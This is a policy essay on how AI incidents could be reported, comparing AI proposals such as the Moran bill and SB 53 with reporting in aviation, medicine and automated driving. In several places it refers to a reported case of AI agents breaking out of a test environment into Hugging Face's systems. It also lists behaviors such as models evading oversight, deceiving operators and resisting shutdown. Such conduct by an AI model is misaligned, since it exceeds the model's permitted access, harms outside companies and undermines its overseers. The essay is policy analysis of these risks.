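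Companies, researchers, whistleblowers and people harmed by AI could send in reports. The hub would initially use the OECD's definitions and accept both incidents and hazards, so a developer could report a near miss or a dangerous capability found in testing. Croxton and colleagues would house it at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that works closely with industry on technical standards but does not regulate it. They estimate the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year.

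They offer companies two main inducements. One is confidentiality, since a contributor could reveal its identity only to the hub's staff. The other is access to data. Contributors that let others see a redacted version of their report could see the hub's data earlier or in more detail. This would discourage companies from reading everyone else's reports without sharing their own, but it would probably be a weak inducement at first because the database would be nearly empty.

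Neither memo calls for a roster of developers or for zero reports (statements that a developer had no incidents). The hub could collect useful cases, but its records would not show which companies had reported nothing or why.

In 2024, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure AI Act, which would have created a public database of AI safety and security incidents. A House committee approved another bill that September, but it would have required only a report on setting up such a database.

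### The Moran bill and other federal plans

In June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a compulsory alternative, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers it covered. Those developers would have seven days to report any of several kinds of event or discovery, including:

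- behavior suggesting that a model is trying to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to systems
- theft of a model's weights, or an attempt with a credible chance of success
- capabilities that could materially help someone carry out serious cyberattacks or build weapons of mass destruction
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious security implications

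None of these requires an injury. The bill also covers near misses, but only if serious harm was prevented by something other than the developer's own safeguards, such as luck or a user's lack of skill. The AI Incident Database's editors make much the same distinction.

The Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable. The bill exempts behavior that a developer elicits solely through a test designed to produce it, but OpenAI had not designed its test to send agents into another company's systems. The agents had also demonstrated hacking ability, and the clause on cyber capabilities has no exemption for tests.

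That clause might be too broad. Many new frontier models are good at finding software flaws, so developers might have to file a report for nearly every major release. The Commerce Department could then receive many reports that repeat what companies have already published.

The maximum penalty is $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A company that filed 30 days late could in theory owe $60 million. The Secretary would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days about any other report.

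Earlier that month, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had released a draft of a broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which also included incident reports to the Commerce Department. According to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), Moran thought a separate reporting bill might pass more quickly. In September, Mission Local noted that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

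One obstacle to a broader law is disagreement over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. Supporters of preemption want one national standard instead of rules that vary by state. Critics worry that Congress would block state laws before it had adequate protections to replace them. Moran's bill would generally leave state reporting duties in place, but it would stop states from using information in a federal report to regulate the developer that filed it.

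SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of California's own if the federal rule is at least as strict. A federal rule can qualify without requiring that reports go to California, so the state could stop receiving them.

The Trump administration has favored voluntary measures. In September 2026, the president and technology executives agreed on a self-regulation framework that calls for controls, audits and board oversight. The framework has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

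### What developers tell one another

Frontier developers also exchange safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its presentation at a government workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), lists three kinds of information that its channels carry:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards
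- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm

The Forum distinguishes this exchange from incident reporting. Information sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and aims to prevent harm, while an incident report typically goes one way, from a company to an authority, after something has happened. The Forum takes no part in compulsory reporting.

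A private warning from a competitor may help a developer fix a weakness sooner than an annual government summary would. But such a warning adds nothing to a public record, and outsiders cannot tell how many incidents the members have discussed or which members contribute.

The Forum also warned against rules under which sharing information could accidentally trigger a duty to report. If telling competitors about a near miss meant that a company had to file a report with a regulator, its lawyers might advise it not to share the next one.

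### How much the forms ask for

SB 53 requires an incident report to include only four pieces of information: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The FBI's use-of-force form has 41 questions.

| Form | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Voluntary hub (proposed) | As little as possible, with room for more |
| SB 53 | Four items |
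| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | A description, when the developer discovered the problem, known causes, security implications and anything else the Secretary requires, with later updates |
| European Commission templates | Start, end and detection dates, product and software versions, what went wrong and the likely cause, with the root cause to follow |
| OECD framework | 29 criteria, including how people were using the system, how autonomous it was, what caused the failure and which groups it affected |

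Sidhu and colleagues attribute such differences to a lack of agreement about what incident reports are for. Four items may be enough to alert an official that something needs investigating, but not to find out why it happened or to compare it with other cases.

A four-item report would leave out much about the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena list questions that outside experts had raised, such as how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, and whether it had seen similar behavior before. SB 53 does not specifically require answers to any of these. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and sent OpenAI's chief executive 16 questions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026). Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything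 the state would receive under SB 53.

A longer form is more of a burden to fill out, as the FBI found when it replaced monthly totals with detailed records. The burden should be lighter for AI developers than it was for police, because the laws cover a few wealthy companies and, so far, very rare events. It would grow if the definition of an incident expanded to cover every near miss.

Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a brief notice for a wide range of incidents and a detailed account for the most severe. Officials would also have investigative powers, since they can't know before an incident what they will need to ask. This seems better than a single form, because it would make minor events easy to report without limiting what the state learns about serious ones.

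### The case for and against compulsory reporting

Participants in the debate disagree mainly about where to set the threshold for mandatory reporting and what a company risks by reporting. Few want either no duty to report or a duty to report everything.

In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that sweeping requirements would burden companies and "just ultimately not produce information that's all that useful". He would prefer a focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Sweeping requirements would also burden the officials who have to read the reports. The Frontier Model Forum says that short deadlines can leave too little time for proper analysis, and that a reporting mandate is no substitute for the ability to respond.

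Supporters of wider mandates reply that governments learn little new from a system confined to disasters. An event that kills 50 people will make the news whether or not a developer reports it. Sidhu and colleagues cite the further argument that small failures can together reveal a serious problem. If 20 companies each saw one agent break out of a test environment, each might treat it as an isolated fault.

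Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, proposes requiring companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, while letting them choose whether to report near misses and operational failures. Her plan would limit paperwork, but reporting the Hugging Face breach would probably have been voluntary. Arnold and Llerena would make loss of control and theft of model weights reportable even without harm. They would also include unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities or security failures.

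Their approach suits an early warning system better, because the breach was informative even though it injured nobody. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law's purpose as generating evidence for future policy. They say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. A definition that excludes the year's most widely discussed AI incident is poorly suited to generating that evidence.

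Litigation is a harder problem. Thierer warns that reports could expose companies to lawsuits. Jeanmarie argues instead that a company that took part in safety monitoring and acted on what it learned could cite this in court as evidence of reasonable care. Both could be right, since participation might help a company that fixed the problem, while a report showing that a company knew about a fault and did nothing would help the plaintiff.

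OpenAI's experience will not reassure other companies. Within three months of its July announcement, it faced a Senate inquiry, a lawsuit and an investigative subpoena from California's attorney general. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, also notes reports of a likely federal investigation into OpenAI and other developers. Arnold and Llerena had predicted in July that under voluntary reporting, companies that offered information would attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. But OpenAI might have faced scrutiny even if it had said nothing, because its agents had broken into another company that had already announced the breach.

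Moran's bill would address this fear by barring the use of a report as evidence against the developer in court. It would also bar governments from using the information in a report to regulate or penalize the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Agencies could still act on the information to prevent harm. SB 53 shields reports from public records requests but does not bar their use in court.

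The protection would not cover the incident itself, so a plaintiff who learned about it some other way could still sue. The bill is therefore compatible with Hawley's position on AI companies, which *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes as "if you break it, you pay for it". The protection would have done little for OpenAI in July, because Hugging Face had its own evidence. It would matter most for incidents that no outsider has noticed, which a clearinghouse is also least likely to find without the developer's help.

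The drawback is that a regulator might learn from a report that a company had repeatedly ignored a known danger, but be unable to use that report to penalize the company. Aviation regulators have faced a similar choice between punishing mistakes and getting people to report them.

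## What voluntary and compulsory reporting have produced in aviation, medicine and driving

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia misunderstood an air traffic clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

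NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to that crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted crews to tell the rest of the industry about near misses. But the FAA could also suspend the license of a pilot who reported her own mistake. It therefore funds the system, and NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run it since April 1976.

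Incident reports can show what went wrong so that others can avoid it. This is the purpose of ASRS, and a single good report, like one from the United crew, may be enough to achieve it. Reports can also be used to measure how often incidents happen, which is the main purpose of the UCR program. That requires knowing what share of incidents are recorded and how many flights, operations or miles they came from.

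### From a pilot's mistake to a public record

Suppose a pilot climbs above the altitude that a controller assigned her. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens if she reports it:

1. She files a report online or by mail, with her name and address on a strip at the top.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without identifying details, to an organization able to fix it.
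3. The analysts combine reports about the same event and choose some for full analysis. They may telephone the pilot to clarify a point.
4. NASA removes everything that could identify her and returns the strip to her as proof that she reported.
5. The analysts code the report by type and cause, add it to a public database and destroy the original.

Most reports never get as far as the database. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20 percent do.

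The FAA may not use her report to punish her. If it learns of the mistake some other way, it can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unqualified.
- The FAA had not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
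- She filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

This protection is broader than the one in Moran's AI bill, which would cover the report but not the incident. It is also designed for individuals, so a pilot can file without asking her airline, whereas most plans for AI reporting rely on the company to report.

The waiver and the ban on using reports do not cover accidents or crimes. NASA forwards reports about accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them, and reports about crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice. Operators must report significant accidents to the NTSB whether or not anyone files a confidential report.

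### Many reports but no accident rate

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023 and has received more than 2.3 million since 1976. Reports fell by 39 percent between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, but the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet, so the drop doesn't show that flying became safer.

The FAA warns that ASRS data "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". Some aviation workers do not know about the system, some groups have more reason to use it than others, and people may not report an event that seems minor. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 of the 8,846 reports and air traffic controllers filed 266. These counts don't show which group makes more mistakes. The waiver probably skews the record too, because it rewards pilots only for reporting events in which a rule was broken.

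The reports can also be wrong. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* cautions that the agency does not verify them. According to the FAA, flight recorder data show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft drops in turbulence.

These weaknesses matter less for learning. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. In 2023, it passed on a concern about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport. The markings met the official standard, but the airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. ASRS reports also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential conversation during critical parts of a flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented, so the evidence for its value is that people act on the reports.

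NASA tried to measure the rates of safety-related incidents separately. Its contractors surveyed 29,000 pilots from 2001 to 2004, SpaceNews reported. The approach resembled the national survey of crime victims. But a National Academies committee found no evidence that the team had planned its analysis or checked the early data for problems, and recommended against using the published data for rates or trends. The survey failed because of how NASA carried it out, so a better one might still work.

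Voluntary reporting can capture nearly all events of some kinds. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares reporting systems in nine industries, cites an estimate that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA, although reporting is voluntary. A bird strike is rarely the pilot's fault and often leaves evidence that several people can see, but few AI incidents share both traits. Most of the reports came through one central system, and at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent.

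### The railroad version

NASA also runs a confidential system for railroad workers, modeled on ASRS. Only 23 of about 800 American railroads had joined by 2022, according to the nine-industry study, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

A few large railroads employ far more people than hundreds of small ones, so the count of railroads may understate the system's reach, just as agency participation can understate population coverage. Still, ASRS and the rail system have the same operator and much the same promise of confidentiality, so those features alone cannot explain ASRS's success. One difference is that the rail system works through agreements with individual railroads, so a company that does not want the reports can keep its workers out, which an airline cannot do with ASRS.

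### Medical devices and hospital errors

Medical device makers resemble AI developers more closely than pilots do, because they report on their own products and a report may lead to a recall or a lawsuit. Device makers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, generally within 30 days of learning about them. Doctors, nurses and patients can report voluntarily.

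*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that device makers file 90 percent of the reports in MedWatch, the FDA's central database, because the law requires them to. Some of those reports begin with a clinician's complaint to the maker, so the figure understates how much the FDA depends on people in hospitals noticing problems.

A group can also submit a large share of the reports a regulator receives while reporting few of the incidents it sees. In 1986, the GAO found that less than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that the more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices. The GAO's figure is too old to describe current reporting, but it shows how few failures a regulator can learn about when the people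 who see them have no duty to report them.

Medical device makers must report adverse events to the FDA, but they often report late. In a 2025 *BMJ* article, Everhart and colleagues examined more than four million of these reports, filed from late 2019 to 2022. About 71 percent reached the FDA within 30 days, and about 9 percent arrived more than six months after the maker learned of the event. Roughly 15 percent had missing or invalid dates, so it is unclear whether they were on time.

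Hospital errors allow a more direct comparison of voluntary and compulsory reporting. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites figures from New York, where hospitals reported 11,028 adverse events to the state's compulsory system between 1998 and 2003. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 voluntary reports from the state over a similar period.

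That is a ratio of 63 to 1, but the two systems probably did not cover the same events. The Joint Commission asked for cases of death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, while the state's "adverse events" seem to have covered more. If only a tenth of the state's cases were serious enough for the Joint Commission, the compulsory system would still have collected about six times as many of them as the voluntary one.

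Dixon and Frase also credit New York's compulsory reports with making care safer. The state used them to write new procedures in 2001, and operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. With numbers this small, the drop could easily be chance. The example is better evidence that officials learned from the reports than that the reports reduced harm.

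A third comparison in the paper is weaker. It compares the 103 registrants in a federal program for voluntary patient safety reports with the country's 6,129 hospitals, which suggests that under 2 percent of hospitals take part. But the registrants are patient safety organizations, and each can collect reports from many hospitals. The federal agency in charge does warn that its database isn't representative and can't be used to calculate how often errors happen.

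Voluntary hospital reports are more useful for learning, partly because they include near misses. In one hospital study that the nine-industry paper cites, 82 percent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1 percent caused major harm. A reporting rule limited to deaths and serious injuries would have missed nearly all of them. But fear of lawsuits stops some people from reporting. In a survey of health-care providers, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law kept their reports out of court.

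### Crash reports from automated cars

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies that make or operate cars with certain automated features to report crashes. The order covers driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human watches the road, and automated driving systems, which do the driving themselves. A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

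The order quickly produced more data. According to Dixon and Frase, NHTSA investigated 42 crashes between 2016 and 2021 that probably involved driver assistance, then recorded 522 crashes involving various levels of automation from July 2021 to May 2023. They think the order probably explains much of the increase. That seems right, although the first figure counts investigations and the second counts reports, and more cars had the technology by the later period.

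The totals are a poor guide to which company's cars are safer. In the first ten months, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported driver assistance crashes. It had a great many of these cars on the road, and they could send crash data to the company automatically. Many other makers learned of a crash only if a customer, the police or a lawyer told them. NHTSA warned about these differences when it released the totals, and noted that it had not adjusted the totals for the number of cars or miles driven.

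A duty to report covers only what a company knows, so it can penalize the company that monitors its products best. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes over the same number of miles. One learns of 90 because its cars transmit data, while the other relies on complaints and learns of 10. Even if both obey the order perfectly, the first will appear nine times as dangerous.

Driverless taxi companies come closer to meeting the conditions for measurement. They run their own fleets, so they should know about nearly every crash and exactly how far their cars have driven. The original order also required them to report every month even if they had no new crashes, much like a police agency filing a zero report.

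A company that is required to report a crash can still leave out the most important part of what happened. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA could discover the omission because the crash happened on a San Francisco street and there was video of it.

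Vague rules make evasion easier. According to the nine-industry study, when NHTSA's requirements for documents about safety defects were unclear, car makers denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers or argued that a problem had nothing to do with safety. One manufacturer later recalled cars for the problem NHTSA had identified.

NHTSA narrowed the crash reporting order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes instead of one. They no longer have to report a driver assistance crash just because a car needed towing, and they have to report minor driverless crashes only if property damage exceeds $1,000. The changes reduce paperwork, and the lost reports were mostly about less serious crashes. But they also make the data inconsistent over time, much as the FBI's change of format did for crime data. To compare totals from before and after June 2025,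 analysts would first have to remove the crashes that no longer qualify.

### The case for combining channels

Dixon and Frase conclude from these sectors that no single channel is enough. They propose three:

- **Compulsory reporting:** companies must report a defined set of incidents.
- **Voluntary reporting:** companies and workers can report incidents outside that set.
- **Citizen reporting:** users, journalists and watchdog groups can report harm that they experience or discover.

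The proposed framework is "federated", meaning that one federal authority would set minimum requirements and other agencies and organizations would adapt them. Every channel would collect the same core information so that analysts could combine the results. This is meant to avoid what happened in health care, where more than half the states adopted reporting rules based on the same national list of serious events, but many changed the list or its definitions.

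They would also create an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, as the NTSB investigates plane crashes. They suggest that AI systems could carry an equivalent of a flight recorder. A recorder would help people learn from incidents, since a report filed from memory often leaves out the cause. It might also reveal the company's trade secrets, and they acknowledge that this risk would have to be addressed to avoid pushback.

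The New York and NHTSA figures suggest that requiring reports produces many more of them, and ASRS shows that a voluntary channel can collect near misses that a requirement would not capture. This evidence supports parts of the proposal, but Dixon and Frase do not test whether a combined system works better than a good single one, or whether its benefits justify the cost. They also leave the definition of a reportable incident to later work, and the disputes over California's law suggest that agreeing on a definition is one of the hardest parts.

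*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* supports using several channels for a different reason. It finds that systems rarely succeed at both learning and accountability (holding companies responsible for past harm). Learning requires people to admit mistakes, which the prospect of a fine discourages. The study therefore suggests that governments may need separate systems, with regulators generally receiving compulsory reports and agencies without enforcement powers running confidential systems.

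Separate reporting systems have their own drawbacks. According to the study, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of which duplicate one another. A company has to report the same facts several times, and the results are hard to add up.

The study also cites cybersecurity research that found 10.1 percent fewer consumer complaints of identity theft, on average, where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about breaches fell 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole. These findings are more persuasive than most of the evidence for compulsory reporting because they measure harm to consumers rather than the number of reports, but they cover only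 one kind of harm.

The rest of the study shows more about how reporting systems are built than about how well they work. The nine American industries selected for it already had robust reporting systems, so it contains little about places where reporting failed or never began, apart from examples such as the railroads. It also does not weigh costs against benefits, and it leaves open the possibility that other policies would serve the same goals better.

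According to the study, ASRS probably would not transfer well to AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Their products cause harm in many industries, so the people who know about an incident may not share an employer or regulator. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programs rely on labor unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. Close cooperation between the FAA and airlines helps bring in reports, but similar cooperation in AI could give companies too much influence over their regulator.

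Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, are more optimistic about borrowing from other sectors. They recommend "adverse event reporting", a term familiar from medicine, to track the harm that AI models cause after release. They suggest that existing regulators could deal with many of the risks it uncovers without new AI-specific powers. If so, a reporting system could be useful before anyone agrees on broader AI regulation, but companies may hesitate to report to a regulator that has the power to act on what they disclose.

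## Whether voluntary reporting by AI developers could give national coverage

Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received about 94 percent of American web visits to seven leading AI chatbots in October 2026. If those three companies reported to a voluntary clearinghouse, it could claim nearly the same coverage as the FBI, which covers 96.2 percent of the population through 17,075 police agencies. The clearinghouse could still miss most incidents if the companies did not detect them or chose not to report them.

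### Five ways to count coverage

The FBI measures coverage as a share of residents. An AI clearinghouse could use at least five different totals:

| Coverage as a share of | Who has the data |
|---|---|
| Developers | New York State, for the large frontier developers on its register; nobody for the rest |
| Users | Pollsters, and developers through their account records |
| Use, such as visits or conversations | Developers, through their logs; web analytics companies estimate part of it |
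| Deployments, meaning the products and organizations that use an AI system | Each deployer knows its own; developers and cloud providers see some of the others |
| Incidents | Nobody |

Developers are the easiest unit to count when measuring coverage. But a participation rate that gives OpenAI and a small laboratory equal weight has the same weakness as the FBI's agency participation rate, which counts a large police department the same as a small one.

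Users seem to be the closest equivalent to the residents the FBI counts when it measures coverage. However, the FBI can assign each resident to one police agency, while one person may use several chatbots. If a woman uses both ChatGPT and Gemini and only Google reports, she could count as covered even though no ChatGPT incidents would be recorded. According to *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis by the OECD's AI team, people who visit a smaller chatbot's website almost always visit ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude too. A clearinghouse that counted users could therefore report almost complete coverage without receiving reports from any of the smaller companies.

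Polls of users are also new. Epoch AI began a monthly survey of American adults in October, and *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that changes in question wording may affect comparisons with Epoch AI's March and July polls.

Incidents are better measured against the amount of use, since each conversation is another chance for something to go wrong. But counting visits gives a recipe request the same weight as a long conversation about suicide. Developers could use their logs to separate the two, if they agreed on what to count and published the results.

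Deployments would matter most for harms such as unfair credit decisions, where the person harmed may never have used a chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues point out that outsiders rarely know how many decisions a system automates. The OECD team's figures leave out AI that businesses build into their own products, and the team concludes that no single measure captures how widely people use AI.

### How much depends on one company

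Estimates of each developer's share vary widely. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) and Ipsos (2026) are based on surveys of American adults. Momentic, a marketing agency, republishes web visit estimates from the analytics company Similarweb. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives a figure that includes apps. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) counts how often chatbots send people to other websites.

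| Measure, 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Copilot | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults who ever use it, February | 44% | 24% | 6% | 17% | Pew Research Center |
| US adults who used it in the past week, March | 31% | 21% | 3% | 11% | Ipsos |
| Share of US web visits to seven chatbots, October | 62.9% | 16.5% | 14.8% | 1.1% | Momentic |
| Share of worldwide web visits to seven chatbots, October | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 0.7% | Momentic |
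| Share of web and app sessions on six chatbots, September | over 81% | not available | not available | not available | EconoTimes |
| Share of referrals to other websites, April | 76.9% | 9% | not available | not available | Statcounter |

A developer's share of national use can depend heavily on how use is measured. In March, one in nine adults had used Microsoft's Copilot in the past week, about a third as many as had used ChatGPT. In October, Copilot's website received less than a fiftieth as many American visits as ChatGPT's, because most people use Copilot inside Windows, the Edge browser or Microsoft 365. If Microsoft refused to report, coverage measured by web visits would therefore fall by only about one percentage point.

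The shares also change much faster than a city's population. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) shows ChatGPT's share of worldwide visits falling from about 76 percent in June 2025 to roughly 53 percent in May 2026. The next month, Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported a market share below half. Momentic's figures show Claude rising from 2.3 percent of worldwide visits in October 2025 to 11.7 percent a year later. If Anthropic had been the only one of the seven companies not to report, coverage would have dropped from 97.7 to 88.3 percent over that year without any company changing its policy.

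ChatGPT is the largest on every measure in the table. If OpenAI declined to report and the other six companies took part, coverage by American web visits would be 37.1 percent, far below the 64.8 percent that the FBI recorded in 2021, when 7,012 police agencies were missing. By comparison, New York City's police, the country's largest department, serve about 2.5 percent of the US population. If they stopped reporting, the FBI's population coverage would drop from 96.2 to about 93.7 percent.

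Concentration also gives OpenAI a kind of veto. If a clearinghouse published national AI totals only when reporting developers accounted for at least 80 percent of web visits, a rule modeled on the FBI's threshold for use-of-force totals, OpenAI could block publication by not reporting. Neither Google nor Anthropic could do so alone. A clearinghouse that depended so heavily on one company would have little power to refuse that company's terms.

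On the other hand, a small group of developers is easy to follow up with when reports are late. FBI staff have to choose which of thousands of late agencies to call, while an AI clearinghouse could call every major developer in a day.

### From coverage to a capture rate

Even if the companies with 90 percent of use took part, the record would not contain 90 percent of incidents. Three rates determine the share that it captures:

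capture rate = participation × detection × disclosure

Participation here means the share of incidents that involve a participating developer's systems. Detection is the share of those that the developer notices, and disclosure is the share of detected incidents that it reports. Nobody has measured these rates for AI, so the following values are assumptions:

capture rate = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.135, or 13.5 percent

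Out of 1,000 incidents, 900 would involve participating developers. They would detect 450 and report 135.

Changing the assumptions shows which rate matters most:

| Assumption | Participation | Detection | Disclosure | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 13.5% |
| Every developer takes part | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 15% |
| Developers detect more | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 21.6% |
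| Developers report more of what they detect | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 36% |
| The largest developer withdraws | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.3 | about 4% |

The last row assumes that OpenAI's share of incidents equals its share of American web visits. Apart from that case, raising the participation rate would help least because it is already high. Participation is also the rate that a clearinghouse could most easily measure and advertise.

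The existing evidence barely narrows the range of possible disclosure rates. Allmendinger and colleagues found only 1.7 percent of incidents in companies' securities filings, while Anthropic gave an account of every break-in that it said it had found in its test logs.

A change in disclosure could also look like a change in safety. If developers began reporting 40 percent of detected incidents instead of 30 percent, recorded incidents would rise by a third, from 135 to 180, while the true number stayed at 1,000. Analysts could correct for this only if they knew that disclosure had changed. Auditors with access to a developer's logs could help, but they would miss incidents that were never logged.

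### Could calculation fill the gaps?

AI meets only in part the four conditions for estimating missing reports: a roster, a measure of size, similar organizations and fairly common events.

A roster of large frontier developers is feasible, and New York has started one. Measuring their size is harder, because the measure has to be related to the incidents. Web visits might help predict how many harmful conversations a chatbot has, but not what an unreleased model does in a company's own tests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran partly on a model with no public users. Arnold and Llerena expect developers' internal models to be more capable than their public ones, and perhaps to have fewer safeguards.

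The lack of similar organizations to base estimates on is a more serious obstacle. Suppose OpenAI does not report, and the clearinghouse assumes that ChatGPT has as many incidents per visit as the other six chatbots. If ChatGPT's true rate is a fifth lower, the national estimate will be about 14 percent too high. The same mistake in estimating the crime rate for New York's police would make a national crime estimate only 0.5 percent too high.

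If a large police department doesn't report for a year, its past reports can be used to estimate the missing data. This would work less well for an AI developer, whose product can change completely in a few months. Mengesha and colleagues assumed rates of undesired responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm. With those rates, an estimate for December 2025 based on the January rate would have been more than seven times too high.

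Whether incidents are common enough to estimate the number at a company that did not report depends on the type. Bad chatbot answers probably number in the millions, so chance would not be the main source of error in such an estimate, though it could still be wrong for other reasons. Critical safety incidents, as California defines them, are so rare that a single additional one could double the annual count.

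Capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many incidents both missed, might seem to avoid some of these problems. One list could be the reports that developers must file under state law, and the other could be the news-based databases. The sources of these two lists are more independent of each other than those of two news databases.

The numbers would probably be too small for a reliable estimate, though. Suppose California received six reports in a year, the news databases contained five incidents that met the same definition, and three were on both lists. The estimated total would be 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. If officials failed to recognize one of the three matches, the estimate would jump to 15. Outside researchers could not check the matching, because the state's reports are exempt from public records requests.

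The lists would not be fully independent either. A company is more likely to report an incident that journalists already know about, which would make the estimate too low. An incident that nobody detected could not appear on either list, so the method could not account for it.

Europe may eventually produce more reports, since the EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader. But Mengesha and colleagues note that those reports will go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. Driverless car crashes would be a better first test, because American companies already have to report many of them to the federal road safety agency, and the news databases cover some of the same crashes.

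### Burglary counts or use-of-force reports?

AI developers would be reporting on their own products and risking lawsuits, so the FBI's use-of-force collection, in which police agencies report on their own officers, is a closer parallel than its burglary counts. In 2025, 62 percent of agencies took part in the use-of-force collection.

Voluntary reporting may cover AI incidents less completely than police use of force, because AI incidents can be easier to hide. An officer's use of force usually leaves an injured person, a body or a witness, so a department that doesn't report it risks exposure. An AI agent that escapes from a test and harms nobody may leave no trace outside the company. The FBI's older voluntary reports missed more than half of killings by police, even though those are about as hard to hide as any event.

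Unlike police departments, developers also compete for customers. Chatbot users who read about an incident can leave within a day, while residents who read that their police shot someone can't switch to the next town's force. Statcounter linked a jump in Claude's referrals in March 2026 to a "QuitGPT" wave, and by Momentic's figures, Claude's web visits more than doubled between February and March.

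There is little sign, however, that OpenAI lost users over its disclosure in July. ChatGPT's American web visits rose 26 percent from July to October, compared with 23 percent for Claude and 2 percent for Gemini. The end of the summer holidays may explain part of the increase, and web visits do not show whether business customers left. Still, the inquiry, lawsuit and subpoena that OpenAI faced are better evidence of the risks of reporting than any loss of users.

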